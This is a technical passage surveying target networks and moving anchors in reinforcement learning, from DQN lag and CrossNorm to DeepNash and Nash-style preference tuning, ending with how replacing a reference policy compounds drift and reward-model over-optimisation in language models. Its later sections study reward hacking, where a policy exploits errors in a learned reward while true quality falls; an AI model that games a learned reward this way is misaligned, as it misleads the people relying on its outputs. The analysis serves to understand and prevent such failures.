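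Even one step of delay can cause divergence. If we change the toy case to V(s) = w and V(s′) = −2w, with zero rewards, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, and train only on s, plain learning multiplies w by 0.4 − 0.6 · 1.8 = −0.68 at every step, so it converges. With a copy one step old, the next weight is 0.4 times the current one minus 1.08 times the previous one, and the oscillations grow by about 4% per step.

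Hard updates every two or more steps also destabilise this problem. An interval of K steps multiplies the weight by −1.8 + 2.8 · 0.4^K, which is −0.68 at K = 1, −1.35 at K = 2, and approaches −1.8 for long intervals. Soft updates in the usual order converge at every positive τ, because averaging cancels overshoots in opposite directions. A soft copy is therefore stable here even with a lag of 199 steps, whereas a hard copy diverges with a lag of half a step. The example also shows that Lee's condition, though sufficient, is not necessary, because small mixing rates still work even though an exact regression increases the error.

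Lee points out that training can converge at both extremes and still diverge at settings between them. This happens in the two-weight example of the previous section if we change two signs. Let Φ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1 as before, and let γΦ′ have rows (−1.5, 1) and (−0.2, 0.15). At α = 0.1, training converges for K up to 18, diverges for K from 19 to 84, and converges again from 85 on. In the middle range, the fast weight has nearly finished its regression while the slow one has moved much less, and the fast weight then overshoots at every copy.

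The reverse can also happen. With α = 1.7 in the one-weight case, plain learning and long intervals both diverge, and only K = 2 converges. So a developer who finds that an interval of 10 works and 50 fails can't conclude that 500 would also fail. How often this happens in deep networks is unknown, because the theory covers only linear functions.

### The cost of lag

Lee's formula for the tabular case shows how much a slow copy can delay learning. Without noise, and with every entry updated at once, copying every K steps multiplies the worst-case error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^K per copy. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, reducing the error to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 460 steps at K = 1, 690 at K = 10 and 4,400 at K = 100.

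*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* tries to reduce this drawback in deep networks without refreshing the copy more often. It first measures how the online network moves between hard updates, using DQN on four small Atari-like games. In about 98% of snapshots, the online network was closer to the next copy than the current copy was, and its distance to the next copy was about a third smaller on average. A label from the current copy that conflicts with the online network is therefore likely to push an estimate in a direction that training will soon reverse.

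The method, called TARL, computes two errors for each stored transition. Let δ be the online network's label minus the current estimate, and δ̄ the copy's label minus the same estimate. The transition scores 1 if both errors point the same way and δ̄ is no larger than δ. Otherwise its score is

|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

Suppose the current estimate is 5 and the online label is 7. A copy label of 6 scores 1, a copy label of 10 scores 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and a copy label of 3 scores 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33. In the main experiments, TARL draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores, still using the copy's labels.

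On ten Atari games, adding TARL to Double DQN raised the peak score in eight, with a median gain of 38% and a wide 95% interval across games, from 4% to 99%. The area under the learning curve, which is also higher when learning is faster, rose in all ten games, and its average went from 0.174 to 0.323. Training took about 3% longer. Doubling the batch size alone gave no such benefit. The gain was smaller with SAC's soft updates. The average area rose from 0.640 to 0.705 over six control tasks, and training took 18% longer.

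These gains don't directly measure the harm from lag, because choosing transitions by agreement may also filter out other kinds of noise. In a more specific test on the small games, lengthening the copy interval from 1,000 to 10,000 steps reduced plain DQN's average area from 0.292 to 0.226, but TARL's only from 0.420 to 0.411. So most of the damage from the longer interval seems to come from transitions on which the copy is out of date.

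Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, instead train the copy by gradient descent to match the online network's Q-values on each batch. In a symmetric version, each network also trains towards labels from the other, with a penalty on the difference between them. They aim to avoid tuning the copy interval. The best interval they found for DQN was 10 steps on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 50 on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and 500 on Pendulum.

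Both versions performed about as well as DQN on average and were slightly less sensitive to their own tuning parameter. They learned faster than DQN at first, but their performance often dropped sharply afterwards, which the three researchers attribute to overshooting in the copy's updates. On this evidence, gradient tracking speeds up learning but makes it less stable, much as a larger τ does.

### Training without a copy

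Several methods remove the copy and stabilise the critic in other ways, most commonly with normalisation. *Batch normalisation* subtracts each feature's average over the training batch and divides by its spread. *Layer normalisation* does the same across the features of a layer, separately for each input. DDPG's control runs used batch normalisation in the critic's layers before the action enters and still did badly without the copies, so not every form of normalisation is enough.

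Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) identified a reason in *CrossNorm*. At each update, the critic processes one batch with stored actions from old policies and another with actions that the current actor proposes. The two batches have different averages, so normalising them separately shifts the estimate and its label by different amounts. CrossNorm puts both batches through the critic together, so that they are normalised with the same averages.

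The toy case shows why this can replace a copy. The features of s and s′ are 1 and 2, and subtracting their average of 1.5 turns the values into −0.5w and 0.5w. Training on s alone now multiplies w by 1 − 0.25α(1 + γ), so w shrinks to zero at any ordinary step size. Raising V(s) now lowers its label, which it raised before the subtraction. Centring the features therefore removes the divergence, which a longer copy interval only slowed.

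Bhatt and colleagues found something similar in larger problems. When they trained DDPG without copies on a fixed set of a million transitions, subtracting the shared average kept the values from diverging, even without dividing by the spread. This subtraction also made Baird's counterexample converge. But using only the average of the stored batch came very close to the unstable region, which suggests that small errors in the averages could bring the divergence back.

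In full training on four simulated robots, with ten runs each, DDPG with CrossNorm and no copies outperformed ordinary DDPG on all four. DDPG with neither copies nor normalisation learned none of the tasks. Layer normalisation was also stable without copies, but scored lower on average than with them. For TD3, CrossNorm did not improve results consistently until Bhatt and colleagues replaced single-batch averages with running averages over many batches. This version outperformed TD3, also without a copy, but it still relied on a slow average, of feature statistics instead of network weights.

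CrossQ, a 2024 method from the same line of work, also passes both batches through the critic together. It was designed to learn from less data without the extra computation of more updates per move, according to *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025), a paper on tracing nerve fibres in brain scans. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that CrossQ achieves state-of-the-art data efficiency on the MuJoCo robot tasks but was difficult to tune on the DeepMind Control suite, another set of control tasks. Adding *weight normalisation*, which controls the size of the network's weights, stabilised CrossQ and allowed more updates per move.

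PQN, from *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), is a version of Q-learning without a target network or replay memory. It runs many instances of the environment in parallel and trains on the fresh data, using layer normalisation and, where necessary, a penalty on large weights. According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), PQN also changes the labels to *λ-returns*, which blend returns of different lengths. At λ = 0 the label is close to DQN's one-step version, and at λ = 1 it is the whole return with no bootstrapping.

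PQN therefore weakens two parts of the deadly triad, off-policy learning and bootstrapping, and also normalises the network. Its success shows that deep Q-learning doesn't require a target network, but not that a developer can delete the copy from DQN or DDPG and change nothing else. DDPG's control runs are strong evidence against that.

The copy is one of several remedies, and a convenient one, since it works with many network designs and needs little tuning. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as the de facto standard in value-based RL. Lee and colleagues discuss alternatives, including DeepMellow, which replaces the maximum in the label with a smoother function that produces less overestimation, and FR-DQN, which takes its labels from the online network but penalizes that network for moving away from a periodically updated snapshot.

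In the original toy case with V(s′) = 2w and γ = 0.9, such a penalty with weight κ = 2 makes w settle at 2/(2 − 0.8) = 1.67 times the snapshot's weight. That value is wrong but finite, and w stays there while the snapshot is frozen. After each refresh, w grows by another factor of 1.67.

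## Moving policy anchors in PPO-EWMA, DeepNash and preference games

FR-DQN's penalty keeps a value network close to an earlier snapshot of itself. Several RL methods similarly keep a slow-moving copy of the policy and penalise the policy being trained for moving away from it. A reference policy serves the same purpose in preference tuning, but these RL methods update or replace the copy many times during a run.

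### The two roles of PPO's old policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and taking several gradient steps on that batch. The steps raise the probability of actions with a positive *advantage* A, meaning that they turned out better than the policy's average in that state. One version of PPO maximises

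E[ A · π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ] − β · KL(π_old ‖ π)

where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. (The two policies stand in the opposite order from the penalty in preference tuning.)

The old policy serves two purposes here. In the ratio, it corrects for π_old having chosen the actions instead of π. If π_old takes an action 20% of the time and π would take it 40% of the time, each occurrence counts double. This correction is valid only with the policy that generated the data. The KL term only keeps the update small, so any recent policy could serve as its anchor, as Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman of OpenAI point out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*.

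They tested this on 16 video games by storing each batch for a fixed number of rounds before training on it. Using the latest policy for both the ratio and the anchor made the ratio wrong, and training became highly unstable after even a short delay. Using the data-generating policy for both made the ratio right but the anchor too old. The old anchor held the policy back, which slowed learning at short delays but helped when the data were very old. With the data-generating policy in the ratio and the latest policy as the anchor, PPO tolerated fairly old data, and scores hardly fell until the data were about 8 rounds old, or more than 500,000 moves.

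PPO-EWMA uses an exponentially weighted moving average of the policy's weights as the anchor. The mixing rate is τ = 0.111 at every gradient step, which gives a lag of 8 steps. Lags of 2 and 32 steps did no better. PPO-EWMA beat PPO by a small margin on all eight games that the researchers had not used for tuning. Adding the moving average also improved a related algorithm, PPG, on all eight. The researchers attribute the gain to a less noisy anchor. The moving average adds about 30% to PPO's computation, not counting the computation to run the games.

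A moving average also lets a developer change the batch size while keeping the anchor's age, measured in moves, the same. If each batch shrinks to a quarter, a lag of 32 gradient steps covers as many moves as 8 did before. With this and other adjustments, PPG learned almost equally well from 256 parallel games and from a single one. The optimiser's step size mattered most, and the anchor adjustment contributed only a little. The anchor's age affects learning, but developers don't need to set it precisely.

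A penalty on distance from the policy from 8 steps earlier limits how fast the policy can change, but not how far it can move over a whole run.

### Why plain learning goes in circles

In the video games, the anchor only affects how smoothly the policy improves. In a game between two learners, it can decide whether the policy settles at all. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and let a policy play against itself with probabilities R, P and S. Rock then earns S − P on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. In *replicator dynamics*, an idealised form of policy learning in continuous time, the logarithm of each action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the policy's average payoff. The average is zero in self-play, so

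d log R/dt = S − P,  d log P/dt = R − S,  d log S/dt = P − R

The three right-hand sides add up to zero, so the product R · P · S never changes. The product is largest when each probability is one third, so a policy that starts anywhere else never reaches that point. Too much rock gives paper an advantage, then too much paper gives scissors an advantage, and the policy circles forever. With steps of finite size h, the policy spirals outwards, and near the centre each step multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + h²/3).

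The centre is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. The average of all policies along the circle approaches this equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to store every past policy and pick one at random for each game, which takes a lot of storage with language models. *Last-iterate convergence* is the stronger property that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

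An anchor can provide this property. Subtract β log(π/μ) from the payoff of each action, where μ is a fixed anchor policy. If the anchor is the uniform policy u, the game's own payoffs cancel out as before, and the distance D = KL(u ‖ π) changes at the rate

dD/dt = −β [ KL(u ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ u) ]

D therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−βt), and the circle becomes an inward spiral. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that learning without an anchor cycles and that adding an anchor makes it converge in a broad class of games, including two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

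Other anchors damp the cycle too, but they shift the equilibrium. With an anchor of 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors and β = 0.2, the policy settles at 39% rock, 42% paper and 19% scissors. An opponent who always played paper would earn about 0.2 points per game against it. A weaker penalty would shift the equilibrium less but damp the cycle more slowly.

Perolat and colleagues remove the error by making the solution the new anchor and solving the penalised game again. In the example, the next two solutions are 29/39/32 and 32/33/35. Near the centre, each replacement multiplies the remaining error by 1/√(1 + 1/(3β²)), which is 0.33 at β = 0.2. With a smaller β, each replacement reduces the error more, but each penalised game is harder to solve.

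Their convergence proof assumes exact solutions and requires that every equilibrium of the original game give every action some probability. They conjecture that the second condition is unnecessary. In experiments with neural networks on Leduc poker, a small card game, they changed the anchor every 75,000 steps, and training converged even with very strong penalties. The choice of β therefore matters less than it does with a fixed anchor.

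### DeepNash

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) applies the anchor method to this game with a deep network. The resulting program, DeepNash, learns entirely by playing against itself.

DeepNash repeats three steps during training. First, it changes each player's rewards by subtracting β log(π/μ) for the player's own moves, with β = 0.2, and adding the corresponding amount for the opponent's moves, which keeps the game zero-sum. It then trains on these rewards for a fixed number of steps, which solves the penalised game approximately. Finally, it makes the resulting policy the new anchor. The interval between anchor updates is 10,000 steps for about the first hundred anchors and mostly 100,000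 after that. DeepNash avoids a sudden jump in the rewards by gradually shifting the penalty from the old anchor to the new one over the first half of each interval.

DeepNash also has a target network, which supplies the value and policy estimates used in each update. With τ = 0.001, it lags the online network by 999 steps. Each new anchor is a copy of this target network. With an interval of 10,000 steps between anchors, the gradual transition means the anchor lags the target network by about 7,500 steps on average, and the online network by about 8,500.

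DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games site, which placed it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. These results are for the whole system, which also includes measures to filter out improbable blunders, so they don't show how much the moving anchor contributed.

A moving anchor is safe in DeepNash because the network starts untrained, so drift destroys nothing of value, and because the rules of Stratego determine exactly who has won. A language model, however, starts preference tuning with useful abilities that drift could damage, and its training relies on a learned estimate of what people prefer.

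### Preferences as a game

The Bradley–Terry formula gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows how such preferences can arise even if no individual's preferences are circular. Suppose three equally large groups judge three answers. The first group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent within the other two pairs. Overall, each answer then beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often, as in rock-paper-scissors.

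If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores answer 1 highest, and a policy that maximises the reward alone always gives answer 1. The equilibrium policy hardly changes. With groups of 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%, it gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 34.8% each and answer 3 with probability 30.3%.

Munos and colleagues therefore train a *preference model* P(y ≻ y′), which estimates the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′. This probability is the payoff in a game between two policies, and a KL penalty ties both of them to the frozen SFT model. Their algorithm Nash-MD first mixes the current policy with that reference:

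π_mix ∝ π^(1−αβ) · π_ref^(αβ)

where α is the step size. The next policy is then

π_new ∝ π_mix · exp( α P(y ≻ π_mix) )

where P(y ≻ π_mix) is the chance that answer y beats an answer from the mixture. So the mixture acts as both the opponent and the anchor for that step. It moves with the policy, but the frozen model pulls on it at every step.

Nash-MD has last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium π* of the penalised game. With a suitably decreasing step size, the policy after T steps satisfies

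KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β² (T + 1))

The bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps at β = 0.1 and about 800,000 steps at β = 0.01. The theorem assumes exact preference values and a policy that can set the probability of every answer separately. Munos and colleagues point out that the mixing, unlike Polyak–Ruppert averaging, is essential to the convergence proof.

Nash-EMA instead uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the opponent, while the KL penalty still measures divergence from the frozen SFT model. It imitates *fictitious play*, a classical method in which each player responds to the mixture of all the opponent's past strategies. Averaging weights approximates that mixture with little compute, but the Nash-MD theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

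Munos and colleagues compared both algorithms on summarising online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's summaries to those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

| Opponent during training | Preferred over RLHF |
|---|---|
| Frozen SFT model | 14.8% |
| Moving average, τ = 0.0005 (lag 1,999) | 32.0% |
| Moving average, τ = 0.001 (lag 999) | 46.8% |
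| Current policy | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD mixture with 12.5% weight on the SFT model | 59.8% |

The more slowly the opponent moved, the worse the final policy did, perhaps because an outdated opponent is too easy to beat. A little weight on the SFT model helped, though. Although the averaged weights of Nash-EMA made a weaker opponent in this experiment, they made better finished models than the last policies did. With the slower average, the averaged weights scored 51.0% and the last policy scored 32.0%. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the game-based methods without tuning each one, and they don't present the results as a ranking.

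### Replacing the anchor in Magnetic Preference Optimization

Nash-MD's frozen reference shifts the equilibrium it converges to away from that of the original preference game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) aims for the original equilibrium by replacing the reference during training, much as DeepNash does. Its method, MPO, penalises departure from both the policy before the latest update and the reference, called the magnet. At fixed intervals, the current policy replaces the magnet.

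While the magnet is fixed and the step size α is small enough, the distance to the penalised game's equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αβ per update. This geometric rate is faster than Nash-MD's. If each penalised equilibrium becomes the next magnet, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but no rate is given. Both results assume that every answer keeps a nonzero probability.

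The practical algorithm differs from this theory in an important way. In the theory both players learn, but in practice the opponent is the same stored copy as the reference and stays frozen until the next replacement. A policy trained to the end of such a round would reach

π_new ∝ π_ref · exp( P(y ≻ π_ref)/β )

which is one large step of plain learning. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.2, this rule takes an anchor of 40/30/30 to 37/46/17 and then to 5/78/16, away from the equilibrium. Shorter rounds make the steps smaller but don't reverse their direction. Where preferences are circular, the convergence claim therefore doesn't carry over to the algorithm as run.

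The language-model results are still good. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for safety. Its average harmfulness score on one set of prompts, as judged by a separate model, fell from 6.4 to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 over the three rounds of training. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered the score only to −4.2, and freezing the reference for the whole run also gave clearly worse results. General abilities improved slightly, with Llama-3-8B's average on six benchmarks rising from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

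The moving reference may have outperformed the frozen one because it brought the policy closer to the equilibrium of the original game, as intended. But it also allows more drift at the same β, so a frozen reference with a weaker penalty might have achieved a similar gain. Comparing the methods at equal drift would help to separate these explanations.

### The destination and the preference model

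In a preference game, a moving anchor can settle at the equilibrium π*, where no answer beats the policy more than half the time. If the anchor is already π*, the policy stays there because leaving would bring no gain and incur a penalty. With a single learned reward, repeatedly replacing the anchor instead moves the policy toward the highest-scoring answers. In exact theory, when the equilibrium is unique, the final policy is the same whatever the first anchor was, and the choice of first anchor changes only the intermediate policies.

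The equilibrium preserves variety only if preferences are circular, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. As the policy gives one of these answers more often, the answer that beats it wins more often, which pushes the policy back towards the others. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time, so a policy trained with a moving anchor collapses to that answer even when training works as intended.

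The final policy is also only as good as the preference model. Like a reward model, the preference model may be less accurate far from its training data, which is one reason Nash-MD uses a frozen reference. Suppose it wrongly predicts that people prefer one nonsensical answer to any other 60% of the time, and rates all other pairs as ties. The starting model gives this answer a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, solving the penalised game multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/0.1) = 2.7, which is harmless if the reference stays frozen. If each solution becomes the next anchor, the odds grow by this factor each time, and after 14 replacements the policy gives the nonsensical answer more than half the time.

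One way to reduce this risk is to use a moving and a frozen anchor together. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) penalises departure from the latest policy to keep updates stable, and from the starting model to discourage exploitation of errors in the preference signal. Its last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium at a rate of 1/T if the log-ratio between the policy and the reference stays bounded. On AlpacaEval 2.0, three rounds of INPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge, from 16.0% to 42.6%. Without the frozen anchor, INPO reached 41.6%, so the anchor made little difference over three rounds.

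A year later, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, dropped the frozen anchor. They argue that it is unnecessary because each update already stays close to a recent policy. However, this limits only the size of each update, and many small updates can still add up to a large drift. Their method, ONPO, uses the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's, which improves the guaranteed rate for the average policy from 1/√T to 1/T. They acknowledge that last-iterate convergence may fail without the KL terms but still output the last policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO scored a relative 21% higher than the best competing method with one base model and 10% higher with another.

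Longer runs suggest that this drift does harm. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) extended SPPO, a self-play method that anchors each update only to the previous policy, to nine rounds on Mistral-7B. SPPO's AlpacaEval win rate peaked in the third round and then declined. They suspect the decline came from over-optimising against the preference model, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. Adding a tuned penalty for departing from the starting model raised the third-round win rate from 28.5% to 35.4%. The gain was 4.9 points with a Llama model and 1.3 with a Gemma model.

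The frozen anchor also made answers more varied. Tang and colleagues measured *self-BLEU*, the overlap between different answers to the same prompt, so lower scores mean more varied answers. Under SPPO it rose slightly over three rounds, from 0.751 to 0.758. With the usual KL penalty towards the starting model, it fell from 0.747 to 0.691. They suggest this is because the starting model has many good ways to answer, and a policy that stays near it tends to keep several of them.

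The preference signal can also mislead because some answers never come up for comparison. INPO learns only from answers that the current policy generates, but the equilibrium may depend on answers that the starting model almost never gives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which INPO makes no real progress until the number of samples is comparable to e^(1/(4β)), which is about 12 at β = 0.1 and about 70 billion at β = 0.01. The paper's method, ENPO, trains an extra policy to find opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version of ENPO outperformed the RLHF and game-based methods it was compared with. Replacing the anchor would not solve the exploration problem on its own, because each new anchor would come from the same narrow set of answers.

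## What deep RL predicts for a moving reference policy

A target network's lag affects how training approaches the solution of the Bellman equation, and sometimes whether it gets there, but each update to a reference policy changes the optimal policy that training moves toward. If the learned reward stays fixed, we can work out exactly where this sequence of optimal policies leads.

### Hard updates

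Suppose preference tuning runs in stages. Each stage trains until the policy reaches the exact solution for the current reference, and a hard update then makes that policy the next reference. Writing π₀ for the starting model and π_n for the policy after n stages, the solution from the first section gives

π_n ∝ π_(n−1) · exp(r/β)

Substituting the same formula for π_(n−1), then for π_(n−2), and so on back to the starting model gives

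π_n ∝ π₀ · exp(n·r/β)

A single run with a frozen reference and a penalty of β/n has the same solution. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore end at the same policy as one run at β = 0.01. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The comparison with value learning is clearer in logarithms. Let ℓ_n be log(π_n/π₀), leaving out constants that are the same for every answer. Then

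ℓ_n = ℓ_(n−1) + r/β

Replacing the reference gives the same update as learning the value of a state that leads back to itself, with a reward of r/β each time and a discount factor of 1. That value grows forever. Ordinary value learning avoids this because its discount factor γ is below 1, which makes the Bellman operator a contraction, but replacing the reference has no such shrinking factor.

The result also holds for DPO if every stage reuses the same preference pairs. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the starting model gives both the same probability, and β = 1. The first stage raises the odds of A against B to 73:27, or 2.7 to 1. A hard update then returns the loss to log 2, its value before training, and the second stage multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. After three stages the model chooses A over B 95% of the time, though only 73% of people prefer A.

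### Soft updates

A soft update is easiest to analyse if it mixes log-probabilities:

log π_ref ← (1 − τ) log π_ref + τ log π

with a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If the policy solves its problem exactly before each update, log π exceeds log π_ref by r/β, again apart from a constant. Each update therefore adds τ·r/β to the reference, and after T updates the policy is

π ∝ π₀ · exp((1 + Tτ)·r/β)

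After T updates, the penalty has in effect shrunk to β/(1 + Tτ). At τ = 0.005, SAC's usual mixing rate, 10,000 updates reduce it to β/51. A hard copy with the same average lag, 199 steps, replaces the reference every 399 steps and reduces the penalty to β/26 over the same 10,000 updates. So lag alone doesn't determine the rate of drift, and under both rules the penalty keeps weakening for as long as the run continues.

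In practice the policy doesn't reach the solution between updates. Suppose instead that the reward pushes the policy's log-odds in one direction by a constant amount per step, and that the penalty closes a fraction c of the gap to the reference. Once the gap has settled, the policy drifts at a fraction

τ / (τ + c − cτ)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. With c = 0.01, this is 9% at τ = 0.001, 50% at τ = 0.01 and 92% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1 it is 100%, because the reference catches up before the penalty can act.

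The same fraction applies to noise. If an unlucky batch pushes the policy off course, a frozen reference eventually pulls it all the way back. A moving reference follows the policy part of the way, so 9%, 50% or 92% of the error remains. Over many batches, these remaining errors accumulate as a random walk. A fast reference could therefore make training less stable, though the weaker correction alone doesn't prove that it will.

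In practice, soft updates average the networks' parameters instead of their log-probabilities, and the two are equivalent only when log-odds depend linearly on the parameters. Take a network with one weight w whose log-odds between two answers are w². Averaging the weights 0 and 2 gives log-odds of 1, while averaging the log-odds gives 2. For weights of 2 and 2.1, the results are nearly equal, at 4.2025 and 4.205. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide while the two networks are close, and less reliable when a long lag or a high learning rate moves them apart.

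When the policy and the reference are close, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference roughly in proportion to the gap between them. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the approximation KL ≈ δᵀFδ/2 for a small parameter difference δ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. Under this approximation, halving the gap halves the pull and cuts the penalty to a quarter.

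### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is dull, B is good, and C is polished but wrong. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 and a hard update of the reference after each fully solved stage, the policy changes as follows.

| Stages | A | B | C | Learned reward | True reward | KL from current reference | KL from starting model |
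|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.22 |

The true reward rises in the first two stages because B gains probability from A, although C gains slightly more. After that, B also loses probability to C, and by the fifth stage the true reward is lower than at the start. The learned reward rises throughout, so it does not reveal the decline.

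Slower updates delay over-optimisation but don't prevent it. With soft updates in log-probabilities, the true reward peaks at 0.32 when 1 + Tτ reaches 2.25, which takes 125 updates at τ = 0.01 and 1,250 at τ = 0.001. The policy goes through the same sequence in both cases. With a frozen reference, the policy would also over-optimise if β were too small, but its drift would stop at a level that β determines.

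The penalty doesn't show how far the policy has drifted from the starting model either. In the fifth stage, the divergence from the current reference is only 0.05, while the divergence from the starting model is 4.22. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a very large KL during training usually means there is a bug or a broken model. To catch this with a moving reference, developers have to measure the divergence from the starting model separately.

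Drift in this example can't exceed log(1/0.01) = 4.6, the value when the policy always answers C. Language models have far more room. A 200-token answer whose tokens have a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.3 allows a divergence of about 240. If learned rewards are normally distributed under the starting model, with standard deviation σ, then n stages raise the average learned reward by nσ²/β and produce a drift of

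n²σ² / (2β²)

With σ = β, each stage ends with the policy at a divergence of 0.5 from that stage's reference, but after ten stages its divergence from the original reference is 50.

### Over-optimisation in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, then declined.

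How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified case in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed. A policy within divergence K of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the gain can't exceed what the best of those 2M answers would offer, about σ√(2 log(2M)). Together these limits make the possible gain grow roughly with

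√min(log M, K)

Beyond K ≈ log M, further divergence brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much preference data raises this limit by only log 10, or 2.3. In the normally distributed example above, with σ = β, going from five stages to six adds 5.5 to the divergence. Replacing the reference once more can therefore add more divergence than a tenfold increase in data adds to the limit.

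Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They optimised by picking the best of several answers or reweighting them, without RL training, so the exact curve for a trained policy may differ.

Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with RL against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). On a medical task unlike the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within the 600 steps of training.

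DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse when they diverge far from the reference policy, often before finishing one pass through the data.

An experiment with frozen references gives a rough idea of what a shrinking β/n might do. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at different values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2. The second column below shows how many exact stages at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one stage at each value.

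| β | Equivalent stages | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 12.4 | degenerate |

Mistral and Tulu 2 both improved at first and then deteriorated, but they began to deteriorate at different points. If the equivalence held exactly, a schedule of ten stages would be nearly ideal for Mistral and too long for Tulu 2.

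### Where the equivalence fails

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. One run kept the reference frozen with β = 0.06. The other used β = 0.3 and replaced the reference every 200 steps. If each stage were solved exactly, five stages at β = 0.3 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.06. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar learned rewards, but the gold reward was much higher in the run that replaced its reference.

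None of the frozen penalties tested matched this result. Lowering β to β/i in stage i while keeping the original reference did better than a constant β but still fell short. If every stage had reached its exact solution, this schedule and the moving reference would have produced identical policies, and therefore identical gold rewards. The difference must come from the path that training took.

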